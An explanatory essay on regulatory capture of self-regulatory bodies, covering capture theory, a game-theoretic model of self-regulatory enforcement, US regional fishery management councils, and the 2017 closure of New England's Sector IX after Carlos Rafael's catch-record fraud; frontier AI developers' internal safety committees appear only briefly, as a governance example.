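# Regulatory capture of self-regulatory bodies, from fisheries to AI safety boards

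## What self-regulatory bodies are and how capture can be recognised

Under self-regulation, the people who carry out an activity also make or enforce its rules. Fishermen vote on catch limits, stockbrokers discipline other stockbrokers, and university scientists sit on the boards that approve their colleagues' experiments on human subjects. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have set up committees to judge the safety of their own products. The persistent worry about such bodies is regulatory capture, in which a body comes to serve those it is meant to police.

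A self-regulatory body makes or enforces rules for an activity and draws its staff or controllers from those who carry out that activity. These bodies vary widely. One kind, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), covers many firms in one industry, often with legally recognised powers. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, describes an SRO as a non-governmental organisation that its members own and operate, and finds examples in accounting, law, health care, education and energy. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a large SRO, oversees American securities brokers. It wrote and enforced rules for nearly 4,000 firms and some 640,000 brokers in the mid-2010s, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, and levied $95.1 million in fines in 2015.

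An internal safety review board is a committee or officer, within one company or the entity that controls it, that judges whether the company's products or research are safe enough to proceed. Under delegated authority, employees of a regulated company exercise a government regulator's power on the regulator's behalf. Internal boards and delegated inspectors each have one employer, unlike an SRO, whose members compete and may want to see a rival punished.

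### Why the regulated get seats

Most of the practical reasons governments have for involving an industry in its own regulation concern information. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (Cherry and Dannhauser, 2016), a paper for the CFA Institute based on interviews with regulators and senior finance executives, concludes that regulators cannot carry out their mandates without frequent contact with firms, because the firms know more than either their clients or the authorities. Van Koten notes that an SRO can also investigate at lower cost than a government, since it has more information and interprets it better.

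It also helps if firms accept the rules. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, points out that voluntary compliance costs less than forced compliance and can work better, and that firms can warn a regulator of side effects it had not foreseen. Her main example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which since 1975 has run programmes that waive penalties for airlines and staff who disclose safety problems. The programmes created a new reporting channel, which has produced about 900,000 reports by one independent scholar's count.

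### What counts as capture

The economic theory of capture starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), an article about government agencies. Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries try to obtain from the state. As a rule, he wrote, it is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may seek cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. Where newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy, keeping them out is worth more to the industry. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Producers tend to win such contests because they are few and organised, while consumers are many and poorly informed. ProMarket (2021) traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, and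 lists a job after office among the ways producers can reward a politician.

Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" went well beyond his evidence. Within a few years the United States began to deregulate airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that incumbents obtain regulation and keep it to shut out competitors. Sam Peltzman, who formalised the argument, modelled a regulator that weighs support from consumers as well as producers, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

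Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture behind almost any regulatory failure. They offer a stricter definition, reproduced in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in which capture is the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision is therefore not capture, and neither is a long run of lenient decisions that the industry did nothing to bring about.

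To recognise capture, someone still has to determine what the public interest required. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. For an SRO, the nearest equivalent is the law that recognises it. For an internal board, it is usually the board's own charter, which is a weaker standard because the company can rewrite it.

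Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong from weak capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book. Capture is strong when a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and what capture takes away, fall below the lowest net benefit that makes it worth having, so that the public would do better without it. Capture is weak when the regulation is still worth having despite the loss. They suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think firms now more often push to loosen rules, which they call corrosive capture, than to build barriers against rivals. A self-regulatory body can go wrong either way. It can shut out newcomers, or its enforcement committee, which investigates breaches and decides penalties, can go easy on established members.

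Reiss objects to the word "capture", which she takes to mean an extremely close relationship between regulator and industry. She argues that using the label ends the discussion, because everyone presumes that a captured agency produces bad results. Adversarial relationships also have costs, and she thinks it is more useful to ask when closeness helps and when it harms, compared with the realistic alternatives.

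Two incidents at Southwest Airlines show why she thinks finding the answer takes investigation. In 2007 it emerged that many of the airline's aircraft violated an FAA safety directive, some with fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently raised the alarm in 2003, but the FAA official responsible for the airline's maintenance was close to its senior managers, and FAA staff warned the airline of coming inspections. In April 2011 a section of fuselage skin on a Southwest aircraft failed in flight, again because of fatigue cracks. The second case was apparently different, despite the resemblance. Investigators found that the airline had carried out its inspections, and that neither the FAA, the airline nor the manufacturer had expected cracks in that place on a plane of that age.

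Reiss is right about the word "capture" as people commonly use it, but her objection has less force against Carpenter and Moss's definition, under which closeness alone is never capture. Under that definition, repeated tip-offs before inspections would count as capture, but a programme that gives up penalties in return for safety reports would count only if the lost penalties did more for safety than the reports do. Reiss concedes that she cannot prove the reports caused the fall in fatal accidents. Like Reiss, most of Cherry and Dannhauser's interviewees thought talk of capture was exaggerated, though they were regulators and executives judging their own dealings.

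### How a body comes to serve its members

The simplest way for firms to capture a self-regulatory body is to choose its members. They can pick people who will not trouble them, so they don't need to bribe or threaten anyone afterwards. There is some evidence from a government agency that appointments matter. Moss and Carpenter summarise a study of mining accidents by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration measurably changed its actions, beyond the influence of industry. Self-regulatory bodies commonly try to limit capture by including public members, who have no job, contract or investment in the industry, but how much these members help depends on who picks them.

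Funding is a less visible route to capture. A body that depends on its members' fees has to consider what happens if a large member withholds them or leaves, and its staff can work out, without being told, that they should avoid upsetting that member.

Firms also control much of the information available to the body. Nolan McCarty's model, which Moss and Carpenter discuss, shows that regulators of complex activities must rely on business for specialised information, so policy can favour industry even when the regulator is trying to serve the public. Such a policy may even be the best option available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

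Career moves usually raise the suspicion that officials went easy on an industry in the hope of a later job. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. A member of a self-regulatory body may still work for a regulated firm. Recusal, a member's withdrawal from a decision in which he or she has a stake, deals with cases that involve the member's own employer, but does little about a member who may want a job at another firm in the industry.

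The last route to capture, which James Kwak calls cultural capture, does not require self-interest. Regulators absorb the industry's worldview until they sincerely believe that its agenda is in the public interest. Luigi Zingales extends the worry to the professions that regulators recruit from and consult. Practitioners almost inevitably share some of their outlook, because the training that makes them experts also teaches them what to regard as normal.

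### Telling capture from weakness

Any of these routes can make a story of capture plausible, but Carpenter and Moss insist that plausibility is far from proof. One of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the field is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would become more inclined to take the railroads' view as it aged. This was a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter, so the letter is not evidence of what the commission did.

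Stigler's statistics have a similar gap. He found that in the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where railroads ran longer hauls. Trucks were less of a threat to those railroads, so he read the pattern as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, which is that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

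Industry and the public may also want the same thing. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, lists this among the alternative explanations to capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed the incumbent broadcasters. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision. They found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence.

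Counting the seats held by industry is also not enough to show capture. Moss and Carpenter conclude that neither an agency's design nor an advantage to industry is enough on its own for a finding of capture. Self-regulatory bodies include people from the industry by definition, so judging them by seats would mean treating all of them as captured, including those that enforce their rules well.

Individual cases are more informative. A body may fail to act on a breach because it lacked the money to inspect and never learned of it, or because it lacked the power to respond. Capture is the better explanation when the body knew of breaches, had the means to act and repeatedly did not, and when letters, minutes or testimony link its inaction to the efforts of those who benefited. Another useful sign is that influential members escape penalties that others receive for the same conduct.

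The explanations can overlap. If an industry lobbied to keep the budget small, the shortage of money is itself a product of capture, and the evidence is in the history of the budget. Politicians may also be at fault. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators called the Minerals Management Service, the US agency for offshore drilling, a captured regulator. Christopher Carrigan's study found industry influence there, but also voters and legislators who favoured the industry and had given the agency potentially incompatible aims.

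### Why an SRO investigates too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) uses a model of financial agents and their clients to show how a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) can fail the public without bribes, threats or dishonest officials.

In the model, a client gives an agent money to invest. The result is either high or low, and only the agent sees which, so the agent can report a high result as low and keep the difference. The client can keep the agent honest with a generous reward for reporting a high result, or can rely on investigation and punishment. The second option is cheaper for the client but needs an investigator, which is the role of the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The SRO fixes in advance the share of low reports it will investigate, and is assumed to pursue the welfare of its members, the agents.

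The size of the reward depends on that share. In van Koten's statement of the model, honesty just pays when

u(r) = (1 − p) × u(d)

where r is the agent's reward for honesty, d is the sum he could steal, p is the probability of an investigation, and u measures the value he puts on money. A cheat whom the SRO catches is left with nothing, so the theft is worth u(d) only with probability 1 − p. The less the SRO investigates, the larger r has to be. Lax enforcement thus enriches the members even though, in equilibrium, none of them cheats. The SRO stops short of zero because clients with better uses for their money would stay away, and it settles on the share that gives its members the most from the reward and the number of clients together. The agents do compete for business, but the common policy blunts the competition. In an earlier version, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2000), in *The Enforcement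 Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization*, found that if agents are indifferent to risk the outcome is the same as under a monopoly.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numbers to the model and tests it in a laboratory experiment, whose results matched the model's predictions. In one version, the investment returns 200 or 20 with equal probability, so the agent can steal 180. An investigation costs the SRO 20 and would cost a government 40. The table shows the outcomes when no government is involved. The rewards and shares of clients are calculated from the assumptions.

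| Low reports the SRO investigates | Reward the client must leave the agent | Clients who take part | Members' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 20 | 1 |
| 37% | about 71 | about 66% | 55 | 21 |
| 89% | about 2 | about 95% | 14 | 45 |

Left to itself, the SRO investigates 37% of low reports. Its choice changes when a government acting for the clients can observe it and then decide whether to investigate as well. If the SRO stays at 37%, the government does best by investigating heavily, and the members' payoff falls to 0. If the SRO does nothing, the government investigates 89% of low reports, and the members get 13. If the SRO investigates 89% itself, the government has no reason to act, and the members get 14. The SRO therefore chooses 89%, which is just enough to keep the government from opening any cases. The members get one point more than if the SRO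 did nothing, only because its investigations cost less than the government's.

This result depends on a government backstop, a public authority that can overrule the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), punish its members directly or take over its work. The government must also be able to see what the SRO does. Van Koten shows that if an SRO can announce strict checks and carry out lax ones, it ends up leaving all investigation to the government, at greater expense. His remedy is fairly light, requiring the government only to verify that the SRO does what it announced and penalise it if not. The result also rests on the questionable assumption that the government itself wants what clients want.

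### An invented example

In an invented example, breaking a rule earns a firm $100,000 and the fine is $400,000. Inspectors detect 40% of breaches, and the enforcement committee punishes half of those. The expected fine is 0.4 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $80,000, so the firm gains $20,000 on average by cheating. If the committee instead punishes three quarters of detected breaches, with the same rulebook, fine and number of inspectors, the expected fine rises to $120,000 and the firm loses $20,000 on average. It breaks even when the committee punishes 62.5% of detected breaches.

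A second body, with fewer inspectors, might detect only 25% of breaches but punish 80% of those it detects. The expected fine is again $80,000, so its members have just as much reason to cheat. The two bodies would look alike to anyone who measured only the amount of cheating, although one has a lenient committee and the other a small budget. Their case files would reveal the difference. Even then, leniency would not prove capture, because the committee might have had poor evidence in the cases it dropped.

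### Six design questions

A judgement about capture therefore depends on some fairly concrete facts about the body, and six questions bring them out.

1. Who sits on it? The answer includes who appoints the members, how many are public members, and when a member must recuse.
2. Who pays for it? Fees that a member can withhold give that member a hold over the body which a compulsory levy does not.
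3. What can it see? Some bodies can enter premises and demand documents, while others take what firms hand over. An outside assessor, an organisation that examines an AI developer's models or safety practices under an agreement with the developer but does not belong to it, sees what the agreement allows.
4. What can it impose? The range runs from advice, through fines and expulsion, to stopping a product.
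5. What does it publish? Unless decisions are public, no outsider can work out what share of detected breaches the body punishes.
6. Who can overrule or replace it? In Van Koten and Ortmann's numbers, a government able to step in moves the SRO from investigating 37% of low reports to investigating 89%.

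## The fishery councils where fishermen set catch rules

In American federal waters, people who fish also draft the rules on how much anyone may catch, through eight regional fishery management councils. Congress created the councils in the Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act of 1976. They cover the sea from about 3 nautical miles offshore, where state waters end, to 200 nautical miles. The councils resemble a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) because fishing interests hold a majority of seats on most of them, but state and federal officials also vote, Congress funds them, and federal agencies enforce the rules.

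Congress gave this design little thought. *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson, 2003) notes that the Act's main purpose was to keep foreign fleets out, and found only a handful of references to the councils in its 1,200-page legislative history. An earlier Congress had been more cautious. When Alaska was preparing for statehood in the 1950s, its governor filled a new seven-member fish and game commission with three commercial fishermen, a sports fisherman, a fish processor, a hunter and a trapper. Congress refused to hand over Alaska's fisheries until the state had arranged to manage them "in the broad national interest", and Alaska replaced the commission with a board chosen without regard to special interests.

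### How a catch limit becomes law

The governor of each state in a region sends the US secretary of commerce a list of candidates, and the secretary appoints council members from these lists for terms of up to three years. The appointees serve with the senior fisheries official of each state, or a deputy, and the regional director of the federal National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). According to Eagle and colleagues, the law requires the secretary to try to balance commercial and recreational fishing interests among the appointees, but imposes no comparable duty to appoint anyone to represent conservation or the general public.

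Each council writes a management plan for every fishery that needs one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), a guide for legislators, a plan must include measures to prevent overfishing and a way to set annual catch limits. The council also divides the catch among commercial boats, charter operators, anglers and sometimes states, and it can close areas, shorten seasons or restrict gear.

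NMFS, acting for the secretary, reviews each plan before it takes effect. It invites public comment and then has 30 days to approve the plan, reject it or approve part of it. If the agency does nothing in that time, the plan takes effect. If it rejects a plan, the old rules stay in force while the council revises. NMFS can write its own plan when a council fails to produce or revise one, but it cannot use that plan to limit who may enter a fishery unless a majority of the council agrees.

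The secretary is therefore a government backstop with limited powers, as Congress intended. A Senate committee compared the councils to a legislature and the secretary to an executive. Eagle and colleagues found that NMFS seldom rejected what the councils sent it. In Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, the threat of intervention alone made an SRO investigate more, but a council whose plans have rarely been rejected has less reason to fear rejection.

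Since 1863 Congress has barred federal officers from taking part in decisions that could benefit them financially, but the councils are exempt from the general federal conflict-of-interest standard. Their members disclose their financial interests instead, and seldom have to recuse themselves. In 2003 one voting member of the Pacific Council owned two 75-foot trawlers that worked in the shrimp and groundfish fisheries.

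### Who held the seats

In *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* (2003), Okey counted the appointed voting members of all eight councils from 1990 to 2001. Commercial fishing interests made up 49%, recreational fishing interests 33% and everyone else 17%. These shares stayed statistically stable throughout. Okey called the process "industry-captured" and proposed that Congress set the shares by law to favour the general public, as an experiment to see whether management improved.

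Eagle and colleagues surveyed the members of four councils, covering the country's most important fishing regions, and more than half replied. They also studied how each council resolved one major dispute, and obtained records of members' financial interests from NMFS. In every year since 1985, roughly 80 to 90% of appointed members had represented fishing interests, and 60% had a direct financial interest in the fisheries they managed. National conservation organisations had a representative on only one council.

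The Pew Charitable Trusts initiated and sponsored the study, so the replies from council members are especially useful, since the members had little reason to embarrass their own institution. More than half said environmental interests had too few seats. About a third recalled at least one decision in which they thought it was unfair for a colleague with money at stake to take part.

### Why the total creeps up

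Eagle and colleagues mainly argue that even honest council members have reason to set catches too high, because a council decides both how many fish the whole industry may catch and who gets them. Suppose scientists advise a total of 10 million pounds, and commercial boats, charter operators and anglers have each been catching 4 million. To follow the advice, the council must take 2 million pounds away from people its members know, some of them in the room. If it sets the total at 12 million, nobody loses anything that year, but the larger catch harms the fish stock. Eagle and colleagues therefore wanted a national body to set the total, leaving the councils to divide it.

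Scientific uncertainty helps a council justify the easier choice, a high catch limit. If scientists say there is an 80% chance that the largest sustainable catch lies between 10 and 25 million pounds, the council can pick 25 million and say that it stayed within the advice.

Two of the authors had already compared quotas with scientific advice for king mackerel in the Gulf of Mexico, in the journal *Ocean and Coastal Management*. Between 1985 and 1999, the Gulf Council set its quota above the recommended range in five years, and at or below the middle of the range in only two. Landings exceeded the range more often than the quotas did. From 1985 to 1996 they were above it in every year except 1989, when the council had set a cautious quota. The excess catch thus came partly from high quotas and partly from the failure to stop fishing when boats had reached them.

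The same council design produced very different results across regions. In the 2003 figures, more than 35% of the major stocks of known status were subject to overfishing in each of five regions, from New England to the Caribbean. The Pacific region had one such stock, and the North Pacific had none. Many stocks there had not been assessed, but membership rules still don't easily explain the contrast, because appointed members held a majority on every council. The North Pacific Council has also kept the total groundfish catch in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands under a fixed ceiling of 2 million tonnes for decades.

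There is also a theoretical case for giving fishermen these powers. Cloutier (1996), in *Conflicts Of Interest On Regional Fishery Management Councils*, draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who argued that people sharing a resource can often agree to conserve it without an outside authority forcing them to. Shared management can improve the data, because fishermen know the fishing grounds, and it can reduce conflict, because they will more readily accept rules they helped to write.

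Cloutier's case study describes a dispute over how the catch was divided. In the early 1990s the North Pacific Council reserved part of the catch in certain fisheries for boats serving onshore processors in Alaska. Operators of factory trawlers from Washington State, who lost out, accused council members of voting for their own interests, and the dispute led to an investigation by the Inspector General. A council can therefore keep the total catch within safe limits and still face credible complaints that its members have used their votes against competitors.

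### A test of special-interest influence

If fishing interests had captured the councils, catch limits should have moved further above scientific advice as those interests gained seats. Dovell (2018) tested this prediction in *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils*, an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University. For six councils from 1998 to 2018, she collected 1,125 pairs of scientific recommendations and the limits the councils then set, treating the recommendations as the public interest. She used regressions to test whether the gap depended on the share of commercial and recreational members, controlling for natural disasters, the governors' political party, and lasting differences between councils, species and years.

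For the years before 2010, neither group had a significant effect in the full linear model. In one related test, councils with more recreational members were less likely to exceed the recommendation. Over the whole period, councils exceeded it only 5% of the time, but that figure appears to include the years after 2010, when doing so was illegal. If every excess came before 2010, the rate for those years would be about 9%.

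Dovell's method would have missed some of what Eagle and colleagues complained of. Where scientists recommended a range, she used the highest figure, so a council that chose the top of the range every year would show no gap. She also picked species with long and complete records, which may be the better-managed ones, and could not find early data for the Western Pacific and Caribbean councils. Her series starts after Congress tightened the law in 1996. The balance of interests also changed slowly, as Okey had found, which leaves little variation for a regression to use. Her honours thesis is too limited to exonerate the councils, but it is evidence against the claim that they routinely ignored their scientists in the decade before the law changed again.

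### The scientists' ceiling

In 2006 Congress barred councils from setting an annual catch limit above the level recommended by their scientific and statistical committees or a comparable peer review. These committees already existed, but councils had been free to ignore their advice. All eight councils had to comply by 2010.

The reform partly achieves the separation that Eagle and colleagues wanted. Scientists now set the maximum catch a council may allow, and the council decides how far below that to stay and who gets the fish. But each council appoints its own scientific committee, as Congress did not create a national body. Committee members are government employees, academics and independent experts, and they must disclose their financial interests.

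Dovell doubts that this gives the industry much influence over the scientists. Members earn little from the work and serve mainly for professional standing, so they have reason to protect their reputations. Most committees also decide by consensus and do not publish individual positions, which makes it harder to pressure individual members. The argument is plausible, but it does not cover whom a council chooses as members.

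The condition of the stocks has improved since 2003. A stock is "subject to overfishing" when the current rate of catch is too high, and "overfished" when too few fish remain. The later figures below come from the NMFS annual report for 2023, the latest published as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Stocks of known status | Reported in 2003 | 2023 annual report |
|---|---|---|
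| Subject to overfishing | 66 (24%) | 21 (6%) |
| Overfished | 86 (36%) | 47 (18%) |

The percentages imply that scientists now know the overfishing status of about 350 stocks, up from 274. The number of stocks in trouble has also fallen, so adding healthy stocks to the list cannot fully explain the drop in the percentage. One weakness in the measure is that, at least in 2003, the councils wrote the definitions of overfishing that NMFS applied to them.

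It is uncertain how much of this the 2006 ceiling achieved. In 1996 Congress had already told councils to rebuild overfished stocks within ten years where biology allowed, and some stocks would probably have recovered under that rule alone. If Dovell is right that councils seldom exceeded the advice between 1998 and 2009, the ceiling could have directly changed only a few decisions. It would have mattered in a case like king mackerel, where it would have ruled out five of the quotas.

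King mackerel boats exceeded their quotas even when those quotas were within the scientists' range. Management plans must now include measures that hold a fishery to its limit, such as closing it during the season or cutting the following year's catch, and these measures may have had as much effect as the ceiling. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare stocks for which councils used to exceed the scientists' advice with stocks for which they did not.

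Dovell's later results suggest that members' interests still matter below the ceiling. After 2010, councils with more recreational members set limits closer to the ceiling. She estimates that a ten-percentage-point rise in the recreational share brought the limit about 11 percentage points closer. This is legal and isn't capture in her sense, but it reduces the margin for error.

### Why cod fishermen dispute the science

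Once the scientists' figure binds the council, anyone who wants a larger catch has a reason to challenge the figure. *Observability and Stakeholder Conflict in Resources Management* (2024) explores this incentive for cod on Georges Bank, off New England. Cod matter to the whole groundfish fleet there because boats catch several species together and must stop when they run out of cod quota. The council's plan divides that quota among "sectors", loose cooperatives of fishermen that are supposed to keep their members within it.

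Fishermen and scientists see different samples of the same stock because fishermen go where cod gather, while government survey vessels tow nets at randomly chosen places. The rules widen the difference by requiring large mesh, which lets young fish escape, and by closing areas where fish spawn, so crews see little of the fish on which future catches depend. In one survey of fishermen in the north-eastern groundfish fishery, only 7% thought the science behind its management was accurate.

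They object that random tows can miss the places where cod are plentiful. The objection has some merit, but the survey results have worsened in two ways. The share of tows that caught no cod rose from 42% in the 1970s to 65% in the 2010s, and the average catch in the tows that did find cod fell from 20.2 kg before 2000 to 5.85 kg afterwards. Fish gathering in fewer places would not readily explain the fall in average catch.

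The model describes harvesters' belief about the productivity of the stock as

G = ρμ + (1 − ρ)F

where μ is what they infer from their own catches, F is the official estimate, and ρ is their distrust of the officials, from 0 for complete trust to 1 for none. They lobby if the extra profit they expect from a higher quota, discounted for the wait, is greater than the cost of lobbying.

To estimate that profit, the researchers reran the official 2012 cod assessment using the fishermen's assumptions, replacing empty survey tows with simulated catches. The estimated spawning stock for 2011 rose from 22,058 to 47,310 tonnes. If quotas were set to match the higher estimate, an industry fully confident in its own view would expect to earn $70 million to $85 million more over three years, an increase of over 70%. The three largest businesses alone would expect $17 million to $20 million, far more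 than a full-time lobbyist would cost.

Even harvesters who suspected the scientists were right would have a reason to ask for higher quotas. If the official assessment was correct and the industry got them anyway, it would still gain $67 million to $80 million over the three years, because the stock would take longer than that to fail. In the simulation, the stock starts to decline by 2021 and has effectively crashed by 2025. There are usually no spawning fish left by the time fishermen can be certain from their own catches that they were wrong.

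These results come from a simulation, so they establish a motive but do not show that anyone on Georges Bank obtained a higher quota this way. The official assessment also had faults. In 2015 peer reviewers rejected an updated version because its estimates kept shifting in one direction as new data came in. That gave fishermen some reason for distrust, but the error did not favour their case, since correcting the same fault in the 2012 assessment cut the estimated stock by about 40%.

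The study identifies two lawful ways to press for a larger catch under the present system. The industry can hire consultants to contribute to stock assessment reviews and the scientific committee's deliberations, or it can urge the council to leave a smaller safety margin below the ceiling. The second is consistent with what Dovell found after 2010. Neither requires bad faith, so such pressure is hard to police with disclosure and recusal rules.

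### Disputes over seats

The councils still divide the catch, choose the safety margin and appoint the scientists, so their membership remains contentious. The secretary's power of appointment can work against critics as well as against the industry. In June 2003 Hans Radtke, an economist who chaired the Pacific Council, lost his seat when the secretary did not reappoint him. "It's just too easy for the political system to mess around with the makeup," he said, and called for more fundamental change.

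Congress has since considered several changes. A 2021–22 bill would have required council members to have more expertise and added tribal and Indigenous representatives to the North Pacific and Western Pacific councils. H.R. 3718, introduced in the Congress that began in January 2025, would again broadly amend the Magnuson-Stevens Act. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that recent lawsuits over the councils' composition may also inform Congress's decisions.

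An April 2025 executive order on the competitiveness of American seafood told the secretary to work with the councils to refine the regulation of certain fisheries, and required each council to recommend priorities. All eight did so by the end of September. In April 2026, governors were still nominating council members and the secretary was still choosing from the nominees.

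## The fishing cooperative that failed to police its largest member

Fishing cooperatives called sectors share New England's quota of groundfish, which are bottom-dwelling species such as cod and flounder. Each sector also reports its members' catch and punishes those who break its rules, which makes it a self-regulatory body. In November 2017 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) shut down one of the region's 19 sectors, Northeast Fishery Sector IX in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Carlos Rafael, the sector's president until that May, had admitted falsifying catch records over four years, and NMFS found no sign that the sector had punished anyone.

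### How sectors police their members

The first sector, approved in 2004, served small-scale fishermen on Cape Cod. They agreed to stop fishing when they reached a fixed cod quota, and no longer had to fear that a race for fish would close the season early. *Fishing for a Future*, a study by Shelley, Lorenc and colleagues for the Conservation Law Foundation, a New England environmental group, reports that the council extended sectors to the whole fishery in 2010, rushing to meet Congress's deadline for annual catch limits. Boats that stayed out faced severe limits on their days at sea, so permit holders with roughly 99% of commercial landings joined. In a survey that year, 46% of those who joined said they felt forced to join or had no other choice. Ostrom's case for shared management rests on people agreeing among themselves, but many of these fishermen did not join a sector that way.

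Each member's permit brings a share of the quota for each stock, and the sector's quota is the sum of those shares. Most sectors let each member catch what their own permits brought in. If the sector exceeds its quota, NMFS deducts the excess from the following year's quota, and members can be jointly liable for illegal overages. Honest members therefore have a financial reason to stop others from cheating.

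The sector employs a manager to do the daily work. *Individual Infractions Can Affect Entire Sector*, by Schreiber, describes the routine as fishermen and officials explained it to the council in 2013. Managers compared vessel and fish dealer reports with the sector's quota every week, and every day once the catch reached 80% of the quota. At 100%, the boats received a stop-fishing order. Dealers were told which vessels were under such an order and were not to buy from them.

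NMFS's *Disapproval of Northeast Fishery Sector IX Operational Plan* (2017), the rule that closed the sector, describes how Sector IX had promised to handle breaches. The manager had to investigate any apparent breach, could refer it to the enforcement committee or order a boat to stop fishing, and had to report compliance problems to NMFS every week. Penalties ranged from a written warning or a fine to expulsion. No sector could operate without a plan approved by NMFS. After consulting the council, the agency could withdraw approval if members were not complying or if the sector's operations would undermine the limits on fishing.

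### One owner on both sides of the sale

Rafael owned a fleet of groundfish boats and Carlos Seafood, a federally licensed fish dealer. He kept all his groundfish permits in Sector IX, where he was president and a member of the board. From the 2011 fishing year, the sector employed his daughter, Stephanie Rafael-DeMello, as its manager, which made her responsible for investigating his boats while answering to his board. The regulations did little to prevent this. They required a sector to have at least three members, none with an ownership interest in the other two, but did not limit how large any member could be.

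On 30 March 2017 Rafael pleaded guilty to all counts in a federal criminal case. He admitted that from 2012 to 2015, reports from 13 of his vessels gave false species and weights for 782,812 pounds of fish. The government valued the fish at between $3.5 million and $9.5 million at retail.

The fraud worked because Rafael controlled both of the sector system's records of each landing, the captain's trip report and the dealer's separate report of what it bought. If a captain recorded a scarce species as a plentiful one, an honest dealer's report would contradict him, but at Carlos Seafood the two reports matched. The misreported fish counted against the wrong quota, or against none, and the sector's weekly comparison would have shown no discrepancy.

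Federal agents caught him by posing as organised crime figures interested in buying his business, and arrested him in February 2016, according to the industry news site Saving Seafood. Neither the sector nor routine government checks had exposed him. In its *Compliance Improvement Recommendations* (2019), the Office of Law Enforcement at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NMFS's parent agency, concedes that the activity might never have come to light without the undercover operation.

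### The sector's response

Rafael remained president for about 15 months after his arrest. On 30 May 2017, two months after the guilty plea, the sector told NMFS that it had removed him and elected a new board with only one member from previous years. It had also barred its boats from using Carlos Seafood as their main buyer, and its enforcement committee planned to discuss the crimes.

When NMFS met the board on 26 October, it learned that the directors had met monthly since May but had changed nothing else about the sector's operations. NMFS had received no report of any investigation, and saw no sign of a fine, a stop-fishing order, an expulsion or a demand that anyone post a security bond. The sector, still managed by Rafael's daughter, had not said which vessel operators had helped with the false reports or what would keep them honest now.

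The sector had also not estimated how far it had exceeded its quotas. Overages should have reduced its quota for later years, but nobody had deducted them. NMFS concluded that the sector had probably started 2017 with too large a quota and might already have caught more than its proper share. It withdrew approval on 20 November 2017. Boats at sea on groundfish trips had to return to port, and none could join another sector until the next fishing year.

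It is not entirely clear whether the sector had a working enforcement committee before May 2017. Its operations plan provided for one, and in 2013 sector members had assured the council that sectors would deal with violations through such committees. But NMFS called the 2017 committee "newly formed", and the sector listed a new enforcement committee among its reforms in comments to the agency. In December its new president, Virginia Martins, again counted "the formation of an enforcement committee" among the changes of the past six months, according to National Fisherman. The sector may have had no committee before, or it may have replaced a dormant one. Either way, there is no evidence of a committee that worked, and Shelley and colleagues report that the sector never took enforcement action against Rafael.

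Martins defended the new board in a letter to NMFS after the closure and called the decision "surprising and troubling" and based on incomplete information. According to SeafoodSource, a trade publication, she wrote that the sector had broken the link between seller and buyer that made the fraud possible. The board was investigating the species, amount and location of the misreported catch, and would then decide on a penalty for Rafael. It was also planning to move its office and accept the manager's resignation. WBSM's *Sector IX Fishermen Meet, Craft Letter to NOAA Regarding Shutdown* reports that she also conceded in the letter that the scheme had "violated the core principles" of the sector's plan.

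The defence has some merit, since most directors had served for only six months and inherited false records. But it does not explain why they had reported no investigation to NMFS by late October, even though the plan required an investigation as soon as the manager learned of an apparent breach. In January 2018 John Bullard, the NMFS regional administrator, wrote that as far as he knew the enforcement committee still had not finished investigating, which he called "a show stopper", as Saving Seafood reported.

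The new board was also not very independent. Apart from a university researcher, the directors SeafoodSource listed in December worked for or owned businesses that served the fishing industry, including a marine supply store, a trawl-gear company and a fish auction. Raymond Canastra, who co-owned the auction, sat on the board that was to decide how to penalise Rafael, though he and his brother had signed a preliminary agreement to buy Rafael's fleet and permits for $93 million. Recusal would have dealt with Canastra's conflict, but the sector had too few public members to make the board very independent of the port's largest business.

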